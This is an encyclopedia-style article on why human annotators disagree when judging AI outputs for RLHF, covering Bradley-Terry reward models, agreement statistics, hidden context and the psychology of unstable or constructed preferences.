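# Disagreement between human feedback sources

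## How AI systems learn from human judgments

Disagreement between human feedback sources is conflict among the human judgments that developers use to train and test AI systems. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict an enormous amount of text. This makes it fluent and knowledgeable but gives it no particular tendency to be helpful or honest. So developers show people samples of its output, ask which they prefer, and train the model towards the answers people choose. But two people who read the same pair of answers often choose differently, and one person may choose differently on different days. Developers mostly use a formula to handle these conflicts.

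### From comparisons to a trained model

AI systems usually learn from human judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, the model writes two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator (a person who compares or rates AI outputs to produce training or test data) picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Some interfaces have a button for a tie. An early Anthropic interface instead had an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, with no midpoint, but the developers reduced each rating to A or B before training on it.

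Annotators cannot judge every response a model produces during training, so developers use their comparisons of responses to train a reward model, which gives each response a score meant to predict human preference. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from its starting version.

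The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The probability that an annotator prefers A depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, it is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, it is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%, and if A's score is higher by 2, it is 88%. Fitting a reward model works backward from annotators' choices to the scores. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, and no other data constrain the scores, the gap that makes those choices most probable is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is almost exactly 1.

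The formula can be derived by assuming that each response has a single true score, that every reading of it adds a random error, and that the annotator picks whichever response looks better at that moment. Under these assumptions, the 27 people who chose B did so because of random error. The formula has no term for who the annotator is, so it cannot represent the possibility that those 27 people might want something else. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that treats RLHF as a kind of voting, also points out that this approach makes annotators interchangeable and treats every conflict between them as noise around one shared score. The survey acknowledges that this has worked well on tasks where people largely agree. Where people disagree, fitting the formula is in effect holding an election, which under ideal conditions follows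 Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

Training can greatly amplify a small majority among annotators. In its idealised form, the last training step multiplies the model's odds of giving A over B by e^(β × score gap), where β sets how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. A 55–45 split among annotators corresponds to a score gap of about 0.2, so with β at 10, the odds of A are multiplied by more than seven. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before fitting anything, which means a 55–45 split and a 95–5 split enter the training data as the same label.

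### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of how often annotators conflict is raw agreement, the percentage of items on which two of them give the same answer. Its weakness is that it also counts matches that happen by chance. Two annotators who each choose between A and B by tossing a coin will match half the time. If each instead marks a random 95% of items "acceptable" without reading them, they will match on 90.5%.

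Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each annotator uses each label:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa corrects agreement for chance, giving 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The correction can be drastic. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for whether models use remembered preferences at the right moments, annotators agreed 97.75% of the time on one quality check. But they gave nearly every item the same label, so chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement, and kappa was −0.010. On another check, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199, so kappa was exactly zero. These low kappas don't show that the annotators were careless. They agreed about the ordinary items, and there were too few exceptions to show whether they would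 agree about those.

A less extreme example comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which scientists judged individual points in peer reviews of research papers. Two scientists agreed on whether a human reviewer's point was correct 84.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12. For AI reviewers' points, agreement was slightly higher, at 87.6%, but kappa was 0.47. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 83% for the human reviewers' points and 77% for the AI reviewers' points, and this difference explains most of the gap in kappa. Not everyone accepts kappa's treatment of lopsided labels. Gwet's AC1, a rival coefficient that penalises them much less, gives 0.81 and 0.84 for the same judgments. Readers therefore need the raw percentage and the balance of labels to interpret any coefficient.

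Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends this to larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It handles any number of annotators and missing ratings, and it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller conflict than a 1 against a 5. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, used alpha for that reason when they pooled four graded judgments of each pair of AI responses. Their data also show that measured agreement depends heavily on what counts as a match. Two annotators judged each of 720 pairs, choosing A, B or no preference. They gave identical answers 59% of the time, or 81% if "no preference" counts as compatible with any answer. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.40.

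### How often annotators agree

Recent raw agreement rates for comparisons of AI outputs tend to fall between 60% and 80%. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts compare long AI-written research reports, with at least three experts judging each pair. Across 5,651 pairs, raw agreement was 71.4%, and the experts were unanimous on 57.8%. Chance agreement here is only about 50%, so kappa is 0.41 to 0.43, which makes this 71% far better evidence of real agreement than the 85% on human peer reviews. The team had also deliberately made the comparisons harder by discarding weak reports beforehand. *TaP* (2025), a project on automated preference data, found nearly 80% agreement among its human annotators, above the 60–75% it cites for comparison. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues,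 2024) found that annotators matched domain experts about 70% of the time and AI annotators matched them about 64% of the time, though the AI figure is now mainly of historical interest because the models are long out of date.

Agreement can look lower when people rate single responses. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 responses from AI assistants, with about five people rating each response. The mean alpha, a measure of agreement, between each person and the average of the others was 0.320.

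Expertise does not always lead raters to agree. It seems to help with literary writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports higher agreement among readers with graduate training in creative writing (Fleiss' kappas of 0.41 to 0.67) than among general readers (0.08 to 0.26). But in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses on mental health using a shared, calibrated scoring guide, and their agreement was low. Their intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from the responses rather than the raters, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the common minimum of 0.40. Each psychiatrist worked from a coherent clinical philosophy, and these philosophies led to different scores.

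Experts and lay people can also differ as groups. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 trained writers and 131 lay judges compare short passages by humans and by AI without knowing which was which. When the AI worked from a prompt alone, the writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases and the lay judges in 44.0%. After the developers further trained the AI on an author's complete works, the writers preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. If these lay judges hardly agreed with one another, like the general readers above, their near-even split in the first comparison may mean that they saw little difference between the passages rather than that their tastes were opposite to the writers'.

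Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, describes a clearer case of disagreement between two groups, though the data are old. In 2021 a research team published scores by three experts and five crowdworkers for the same 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Each crowdworker's scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were clearly responding to something in common. But their average score was almost uncorrelated with the experts' average (0.006 to 0.072). The crowdworkers' scores varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that had written the summary, while the experts' scores did separate the systems. The reason for this difference is unclear, partly because the experts, unlike the crowdworkers, rated in two rounds and saw each other's scores before the second. High agreement within a group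 does not guarantee that its members are judging what the developer intended.

Experts and crowdworkers can largely agree. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), where the task was labeling hate speech on TikTok rather than judging AI outputs, an expert agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of items, a kappa of 0.73. The crowdworkers agreed less with each other, with an average kappa of 0.47.

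### Where human judgments still enter

Developers have stopped relying on human judgments for some tasks. A program can check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code, so developers train models on the result. Other tasks have no such test, and for these *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) recommends rubrics, written criteria against which an AI grades each response. It lists partial credit, quality of explanation, safety and teaching as good uses. Developers can also have a language model compare responses in place of a person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its main title with Lambert's book, reports that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost, but that many systems still use some human supervision to maintain quality. According to Lambert,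 the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

AI systems also learn from human judgments indirectly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, collected no new human labels for its RLHF stage. It took only the prompts from an existing set of human comparisons and used a ready-made reward model for all the scoring, so any human disagreement behind that reward model had already been resolved. Lv and colleagues used experts' choices to train a model that writes rubrics, but first reduced the choices on each pair to a majority vote. The experts split on roughly 42% of pairs, and for those pairs the training data left out the minority's view. Halpern and colleagues observe that written principles don't avoid the problem either, because someone still has to decide which principles to include and which one yields when two conflict.

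### A hundred annotators and an even split

Suppose 100 annotators compare two responses, and 50 choose A and 50 choose B. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes gives the two responses equal scores. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) point out in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that very different groups of people could have produced this count.

An even split among 100 annotators choosing between two responses can have several causes. Each annotator may be choosing almost at random, perhaps because the responses are long and technical and everyone reads in a hurry, so the choice depends on whichever detail they happen to notice. The annotators may instead form two firm camps, with 50 who want a blunt answer and 50 who want a gentle one. Or all 100 may be indifferent and have picked a side only because they couldn't mark a tie.

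If annotators split evenly between answers A and B because of random error, averaging their votes is right. The votes are noisy measurements of one quantity, and more votes or more careful ones will improve the estimate. If the annotators instead form two camps with firm preferences, the average matches neither camp's view. Equal scores give training no reason to move the model towards A or B, so the model keeps whatever leaning it happened to pick up earlier in training, which puts one camp at a disadvantage. Saravanan and colleagues would personalise in this case, giving each camp the answer it wants, provided the system can tell who is asking. Personalising would be a mistake when the split comes from random error, because the system would record momentary inattention as a lasting preference. If everyone is indifferent, there is no preference to estimate or to personalise. Paying for more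 forced choices would only produce more arbitrary answers, so the developer does better to let people abstain or to ask them something else.

So the developer needs to know which group produced the votes, but can't tell from the votes themselves. Collecting more anonymous votes would not help, because an even split among ten thousand would still be consistent with all three explanations.

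## When two judgments concern the same target

All three explanations of the even split assume that the 100 annotators answered the same question, but they may not have. If 50 judged which response was more informative and the other 50 judged which was kinder, they haven't yet disagreed, since all 100 might accept that A is more informative and B is kinder.

### What counts as the same target

A target is the thing judged together with the question asked about it. When an annotator compares two AI responses, the target is the prompt, the two responses and the criterion, such as "Which is more helpful?" Two people disagree only if they give conflicting answers about the same target. A doctor can, without contradiction, tell one patient that coffee is fine and warn another, who has high blood pressure, to avoid it.

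Annotators all see the same words, but the words rarely specify who is asking, what the answer is for or what the developer means by "helpful". Each annotator supplies these parts of the target, usually without noticing.

One test that follows from the definition is to give both annotators the missing details and ask them again. If the conflict disappears, they were probably judging different targets. If it remains, they disagree about the same target, or one of them has made a mistake. Some conflicts would disappear on a second asking through random error alone, so a careful tester also asks some annotators again without telling them anything new. Nobody can state every detail, so a remaining conflict may only mean that the tester specified the wrong ones.

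### How targets differ unnoticed

Most obviously, the prompt can leave something unspecified. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, give the example of a user who told an AI system to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response introduced itself as a robust and scalable server. The other displayed a command prompt and asked what to do next. Both are sensible readings of the request, but an annotator who has only one of them in mind will think the other response didn't do what the user asked.

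Such gaps are common. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used an AI model to classify 3,580 prompts from five datasets for testing language models. A prompt could fall into several classes. Only about 2% were ambiguous in the strict sense, like "What is a transformer?", but 18% lacked information that any answer would need, 19% depended on opinion and 76% were open-ended. Three AI models each classified just over half of the prompts as needing more context.

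The instructions can differ too. Anthropic collected one set of comparisons by asking people which response was more helpful and another by asking which was less harmful, and developers often train one reward model on both. Someone can consistently prefer a full answer under the first instruction and a refusal under the second, but these choices look like a conflict in the merged data.

Sometimes annotators disagree because they lack a fact they need to judge the item. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) describes a post containing a reclaimed slur, where nobody can say whether it is hate speech without knowing who wrote it. An annotator who recognises the writer and one who guesses wrongly are in effect judging different posts. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) call this impossibility, because the data don't contain enough to settle the answer,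 and distinguish it from ambiguity, which comes from faulty instructions. Better instructions fix ambiguity, but impossibility requires adding to the data or discarding the item. Managers who mistake either for carelessness sometimes reject annotators' work and refuse to pay for it, which is unfair and doesn't fix the problem.

Missing details about the asker seem to explain some of the conflict between annotators, but far from most of it. Malaviya and colleagues attached context to prompts as questions and answers, for instance adding to "Is coffee good for you?" that the asker has hypertension. Three people judged each case, with or without the context, for a total of 2,700 ratings. Context raised agreement between people by about 3 to 5 percentage points, which is small given that annotators typically conflict on 20–40% of comparisons. The context itself may not account for the whole increase,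 because people who saw it had to check each response against it point by point before judging, and a checklist alone might increase agreement.

### When a criterion means different things

The word "helpful" is harder to pin down than a prompt. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, suggest that one annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. They call this measurement non-invariance, a term from psychological testing for a question that works differently for different groups of people. Invariance holds when

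$$P(y \mid \theta, g) = P(y \mid \theta)$$

Here y is a person's answer, θ is the level of whatever the question should measure, and g is the person's group. Once θ is fixed, group membership should make no difference to the answer. *Assessing Measurement Invariance With Bifactor IRT Models* illustrates this with a reading test. If students from two cohorts read equally well but have different chances of getting an item right, the item is measuring something besides reading. This problem, called non-invariance, is a fault in the instrument. A systematic review, *Measurement invariance of Attention Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder symptom criteria*, compares checking for it to checking that a scale works the same way for boys and girls before comparing their weights.

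In annotation, θ describes the text being judged rather than the annotator. It might be how informative a response is or how hateful a comment is. The annotators and the wording of the question are both part of the measuring instrument.

Retests cannot reveal this problem, because they compare a person's answers with that same person's earlier ones. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative in March will probably still do so in June. This person looks like an ideal annotator, with stable and genuine preferences, but is answering a question the developer didn't mean to ask.

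Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis can detect when a question works differently for two groups, because it compares their answers across several related questions. Suppose two groups rate responses for accuracy, clarity, warmth and helpfulness. If one group gives much higher helpfulness ratings to responses that both groups rate as equally accurate, clear and warm, then the helpfulness question works differently for that group. The comparison needs anchors, which are questions that work the same way for both groups, and often nobody knows in advance which those are. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem.

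Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, applied the same idea to 10,000 annotators who had rated 50,000 social media comments on ten aspects of hate speech, such as insult and violence. Their model gives the odds that an annotator chooses rating k over the next one down:

$$\log \frac{p_{k}}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

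Ratings rise with a comment's hatefulness θ and fall with the other terms. δ is higher for extreme items such as genocide, α is higher for annotators who are reluctant to call anything hateful, and τ marks the step between neighbouring ratings. Even with hatefulness held fixed in this way, annotators were more likely to find elements of hate speech in comments aimed at their own racial group. They may define hate speech more broadly in those cases, or they may recognise insults that other people miss. The analysis cannot distinguish between these explanations.

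A failed invariance test may also have little to do with meaning. In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021), 170 people rated one hateful post and one neutral post, and the researchers concluded that older and younger people hold different beliefs about such content. But the two age groups passed the tests of whether the items tracked the same underlying judgments and had the same baselines. They differed only in how widely their answers scattered, which is weak evidence of different meanings. With only 27 people in the older group, though, the tests could easily have missed a real difference.

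Interviews can reveal why annotators disagree. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), three annotators rated how demanding various test questions were, then met to discuss every rating that differed by two or more points. Some disagreements arose because an annotator had misread a term or lacked the knowledge to judge a question, and others because of cultural background. A few ratings made no sense even to the annotators who had given them.

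Most preference datasets don't allow either method. They record only one overall choice per pair, so there are no related questions to compare. They often don't record who made the choice either, so researchers can't interview the annotators.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proposed a single definition that covers all these cases. Hidden context is anything that affects a judgment but is not given to the reward model. An ordinary utility function u(a) gives each response a number for how good it is. Theirs is u(a, z), where z stands for everything unobserved. For any particular z, the annotator picks the response with the higher utility. The training data reveal only the average over all the values of z:

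$$p(a,b) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\mathbf{1}\{u(a,z) > u(b,z)\}\right]$$

This is the share of cases in which a beats b, with ties counting as half. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Its users vote on whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the users come from richer families, most vote against seeing it, and training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which greatly harms the students who need it. Here z is family income, which affects the votes but is not in the data.

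The same definition covers a fact that annotators know and the model doesn't, a switch between two objectives, and differences in taste between people. It even covers random error. If each response has a fixed value μ(a) and the annotator's impression differs from it by a random amount, z can be that amount.

This breadth is useful for working out what a reward model will learn from anonymous choices, but it hides differences that matter for deciding what to do about the disagreement. Like the even split, an 80–20 split could come from firm preferences or from random error. If the errors follow a standard normal distribution, a gap of 1.19 between the two values of μ produces this split. It could also come from a dataset in which people judged 80% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 20% on harm, and fully agreed on both questions. In that case, the only step needed is to record which question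 each person answered.

Part of z describes the target, such as the objective or the asker's situation. Another part describes the annotator, and another describes temporary conditions, such as a lapse of attention. Two judgments concern different targets only when the part of z that describes the target differs between them.

### What annotators conflict over

Zhang and colleagues studied which of these differences cause real conflicts. They obtained the individual judgments for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had previously released only merged judgments. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and marked their preference as slight or significant, or declared a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers derived preferences for about 12,000 pairs from the differences between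 scores, treating a difference of 1 point as slight and 2 or more as significant.

A pair counted as contested if annotators favoured different responses, unless every judgment was a tie or a slight preference. By this rule, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. Under a stricter rule that requires significant preferences in both directions, HelpSteer2 had the higher share, at 15% compared with 11% in MultiPref.

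The researchers then read 100 contested pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. The last column of the table below shows the results of the test from earlier in this section and is not part of their study.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Likely kind of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% | Different targets |
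| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Taste or different targets |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% | Taste |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Taste |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% | Different targets |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% | Values or different targets |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% | Error or different targets |
| Refusals | Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% | Values or different targets |
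| Refusals | One refusal against another | 20% | 0% | Taste |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% | Error |

Complexity belongs with targets because the right level mostly depends on who is asking. One user had overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wanted an explanation. Two annotators could agree about what would suit a physics student and what would suit a child, and still choose differently because they pictured different readers. Capability refusals are rare and odd. In one, the user asked for "Three x 9 minus s3v3n", and a response said the expression couldn't be evaluated. An annotator who accepted that probably didn't see that the answer is 20.

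The percentages in each column add up to about 160 because a pair could have several causes. The percentages also depend on the prompts. Safety refusals and clashes between two refusals appear only in MultiPref, probably because it includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness collection. The samples are also small. Even if the figures include every pair the researchers read, a figure of 20% would have a margin of error of about six points.

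Three of the researchers independently coded 50 more contested pairs from each dataset to check the categories. When the full set of causes had to match, kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. With partial credit for overlapping sets, alpha was 0.68 and 0.62, respectively. This agreement is modest for people applying categories from their own project.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than annotators' errors, and that factors such as complexity, verbosity or unclear prompts influence more than 75% of them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) restates this as a finding that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of conflicts. The coding doesn't fully support these claims. The "errors" in the table are mistakes in the AI responses, and the table has no category for annotators who clicked carelessly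 or would have chosen differently the next day. The researchers inferred causes from the text without asking the annotators. They also coded only contested pairs, so they couldn't tell whether differences in length are more common in those pairs than in pairs on which everyone agreed. The study does show that contested pairs usually contain a visible difference that sensible people could weigh differently, so it is unsafe to assume that the conflicts are noise.

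### Three hard cases

Verbosity is the most frequent cause of disagreement in both datasets and the hardest to classify. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other 53. One annotator may have pictured someone standing in a shop, and the other someone planning weeks ahead. These are different targets, and a sentence about the asker's situation would resolve the conflict. Or both may have pictured the same person, and one of them likes thorough answers. Zhang and colleagues treat length as a matter of individual taste, while Malaviya and colleagues list it among the details missing from the prompt, to be settled by asking how long the answer should be. But telling annotators that the asker wants a short answer nearly tells them which response to pick, so their choices then reveal little about their own preferences.

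Annotators can also disagree about refusals for different reasons. A user designing a video game about overthrowing the US government asked what to include, and one response refused while the other helped. If one annotator chose the more helpful response and the other chose the less harmful one, they answered different questions. If they disagreed about whether the game was a pretext, they made different guesses about the user's intentions. If both took the user at their word and judged what an assistant should do, all things considered, they disagreed about how much risk is worth accepting, which is a difference in values that more detail won't resolve.

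Factual mistakes cause a different kind of disagreement, because one annotator may notice a mistake that another misses. A HelpSteer2 user asked about an algorithm for finding a generator of a multiplicative group, a problem in number theory, and one response offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which is a method for finding prime numbers. An annotator who knows this marks the response down, while one who doesn't is impressed. Both are judging the same target, and both probably prefer correct answers. Zhang and colleagues note earlier evidence that people's ratings of correctness and of overall quality agree almost perfectly, so an annotator who notices a mistake usually marks the response down for it.

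This conflict comes from a systematic error by the second annotator. That annotator would make the same mistake if asked again next month, so a retest would make the error look like a stable preference. Collecting more votes won't help either if most annotators lack the relevant knowledge. The remedy is to point out the mistake and ask again.

The reclaimed slur also involved a missing fact, but in that case the post didn't show who had written it, and the right answer depended on the author. The question about generators has no such gap, so the response is wrong whether or not the annotator can tell. A missing fact is part of the target only if the item being judged leaves it open; otherwise, an annotator's ignorance of it is a source of error.

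### Whether every conflict is a difference of target

One could object that any disagreement disappears if the context is specified precisely enough. We could then say that one annotator judged which necklace answer is better for people who enjoy detail, and the other judged which is better for people who don't. In the extreme case, the context specifies the annotator, so that A is better for Ann and B is better for Ben. The formula u(a, z) allows this, because if z includes everything about each person, everyone shares the same function u and no one disagrees.

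This redescription is always possible, but it doesn't help the developer, because a model that has to give Ann and Ben the same answer must still choose whose z to favour. The word "disagreement" is useful only if there is a limit on what can go into a target. A reasonable limit is to include a detail only if someone can state it without mentioning the annotators or their preferences, and if both sides would accept it as a clarification of what they were asked. Under this rule, a target could include the fact that the asker is standing in a shop, but not that the asker has Ben's tastes.

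Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rewriting the question when annotators interpret "helpful" differently, and considering personalisation when their values differ. But these causes can be hard to separate, because someone may read "helpful" as supportive because they believe people need support from an assistant. If the developer replaces the word with "informative", annotators may agree more, but whoever wrote the instructions has then decided what an assistant is for. Clearer wording also doesn't always produce agreement. Sang and Stanton cite an experiment in which annotators read Twitter's definition of hateful conduct and moved their opinions towards it, yet alpha was only 0.29. The psychiatrists who scored answers on mental health also disagreed, despite sharing a calibrated guide.

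Developers can make such cases clearer by asking annotators separately which response is more informative, which is more supportive, and which the assistant should give. If annotators agree on the first two questions but disagree on the third, they see the responses the same way but want different things from the assistant.

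## Random error and answers without a settled preference

Even when the target is clear, an annotator who repeats the same comparison a few days later will often choose the other response. They may prefer one of the two and have misjudged it on one of the days, or they may have no preference and have picked a response because the task required an answer. A developer who sees only the two choices can't tell which explanation is right.

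### Error around a real preference

The standard theory of such misjudgments is almost a century old. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that one person who compares the same two weights, or the same two samples of handwriting, gives different answers on different occasions. He concluded that the impression an object makes is not fixed. A sample of handwriting usually gives a reader a certain impression of quality, but on any one occasion it may look better or worse than that, and the reader picks whichever sample looks better at the time. His law works backward from the choices to the distance between the two samples:

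$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

S₁ and S₂ are the samples' usual impressions on the reader, and σ₁ and σ₂ are how much those impressions vary. An ambiguous sample has a large σ. The term x₁₂ is the share of comparisons that sample 1 wins, converted into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 73% becomes 0.61. The correlation r accounts for influences that affect both impressions at once. For example, a reader in a generous mood sees more merit in both samples, so the mood largely cancels out when the reader compares them. It would not cancel out if the reader rated the two samples on different days, which is one reason to collect comparisons.

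The Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic curve, which has almost the same shape as the normal curve and makes the arithmetic easier. This model and its normal-curve equivalent are called random utility models because they add random error to a fixed value for each option.

In these models, someone with a real preference can still be very inconsistent. If a person chooses A with probability p each time, independently, they will give the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². When p is 73%, which is a Bradley-Terry gap of 1, this is 61%, so a person whose preference for A never changes would still contradict themselves on 39% of retests.

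Nobody can show that a particular choice was an error. In a companion paper, *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone noted that his proportions are proportions of similar judgments rather than correct ones. If a person who usually chooses A chooses B, that choice is an error only in the sense that it differs from their usual one.

The theory also describes one person who judges many times, whereas developers usually have many people who each judge once. Thurstone was willing to substitute the group for the individual, provided the group is not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about the specimen. He thought this fairly safe for weights but less certain for handwriting, and AI responses are much more like handwriting than weights.

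### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues draw the opposite possibility from the work of the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964, he analysed interviews in which the same American voters answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had tossed a coin. Their party loyalties were far more stable.

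Voters' 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers just as well as their 1958 answers did. If voters had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor. Converse proposed that the public consists of a core with fixed opinions and a remainder who answer at random. He tested this model on a question about whether government or private business should provide housing and electrical power, and it fit the answers almost perfectly. Fewer than 20% of voters belonged to the core on that question. The model fit other questions less well, and for those he allowed for a small third group who had really changed sides.

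An answer from someone without a settled preference is called a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that answers change a lot when a survey adds a "don't know" option.

Converse's evidence rules out steady drift better than it rules out random error. If every voter had a lasting leaning and misreported it at random, the 1956 answers would still predict the 1960 answers as well as the 1958 answers did. Converse replied that people who had brought up a topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the same questions, so the questions were not hopelessly vague. This supports his view, but people who care about a topic may simply make fewer errors when answering questions about it.

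Ghafouri and colleagues expect non-attitudes mainly where annotators must judge something abstract or unfamiliar, such as whether an answer is politically neutral. Comparing two concrete responses is easier than taking a position on federal housing policy, as people were asked to do in Converse's interviews.

### Preferences that the question creates

People can also care about the relevant considerations without ever having weighed them against each other. The question then draws their attention to some of these considerations, and they form a preference from those. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic illustrates the idea with a baseball umpire who insists that pitches are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the research mostly supports the view that people construct their preferences when asked.

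Much of that research concerns gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had people choose between pairs of bets and later put a price on each bet separately. They then repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, which they describe in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. One pair of bets there, with chips worth 25 cents each, was:

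- an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24
- a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5

Gamblers chose between a safer bet and a long shot, each of which wins 9 chips on average. They chose the two about equally often, but about 88% of them set a higher selling price on the long shot, even 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

Random mistakes should produce reversals in both directions. But because the choices split about evenly, these figures imply that only about 11% of the people who chose the long shot priced the safer bet higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain this imbalance by proposing that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward for the risks, usually not far enough. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the chance of winning. In a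 later experiment that Slovic describes, replacing cash prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners cut reversals from 41% to 24%, as one would expect if people start from a sum of money when setting prices.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result. They listed 13 objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have made people behave oddly, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, so people can learn to answer consistently under those conditions.

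Retests would miss many of these reversals, because a constructed preference can be stable as long as the question stays the same. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had chosen the safer of two bets three times out of three. But he had bid 500, 650 and 550 points for the riskier bet, and only 400 each time for the safer one. If they had repeated only the choices or only the bids, he would have looked consistent.

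Annotators compare two responses for some datasets and score each response separately for others, much as people in the gambling experiments either chose between bets or priced each one. Developers often convert scores into preferences as if the two methods were interchangeable, but those experiments suggest they may not be.

### Asking the same person twice

Researchers seldom ask annotators the same question twice, so there is little direct evidence of how consistently they judge AI outputs. Some evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants compared pairs of responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. An AI model had written one response with access to facts about the participant and the other without. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without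 seeing their earlier choices.

| Original judgment | Same response preferred after three days | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Participants failed to repeat almost a third of their choices, even though the conditions favoured consistency. The queries were their own, so they knew who was asking and why, and the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially. Not all of the changes were complete reversals. None of the 75 original judgments was a tie, but participants could answer "about the same" the second time, which would count as a change.

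The 75 judgments came from only ten people, so they are not fully independent, and the margin of error would be about 11 points even if they were. The gap between slight and strong preferences is in the expected direction, but with only 29 and 46 comparisons it could easily be due to chance.

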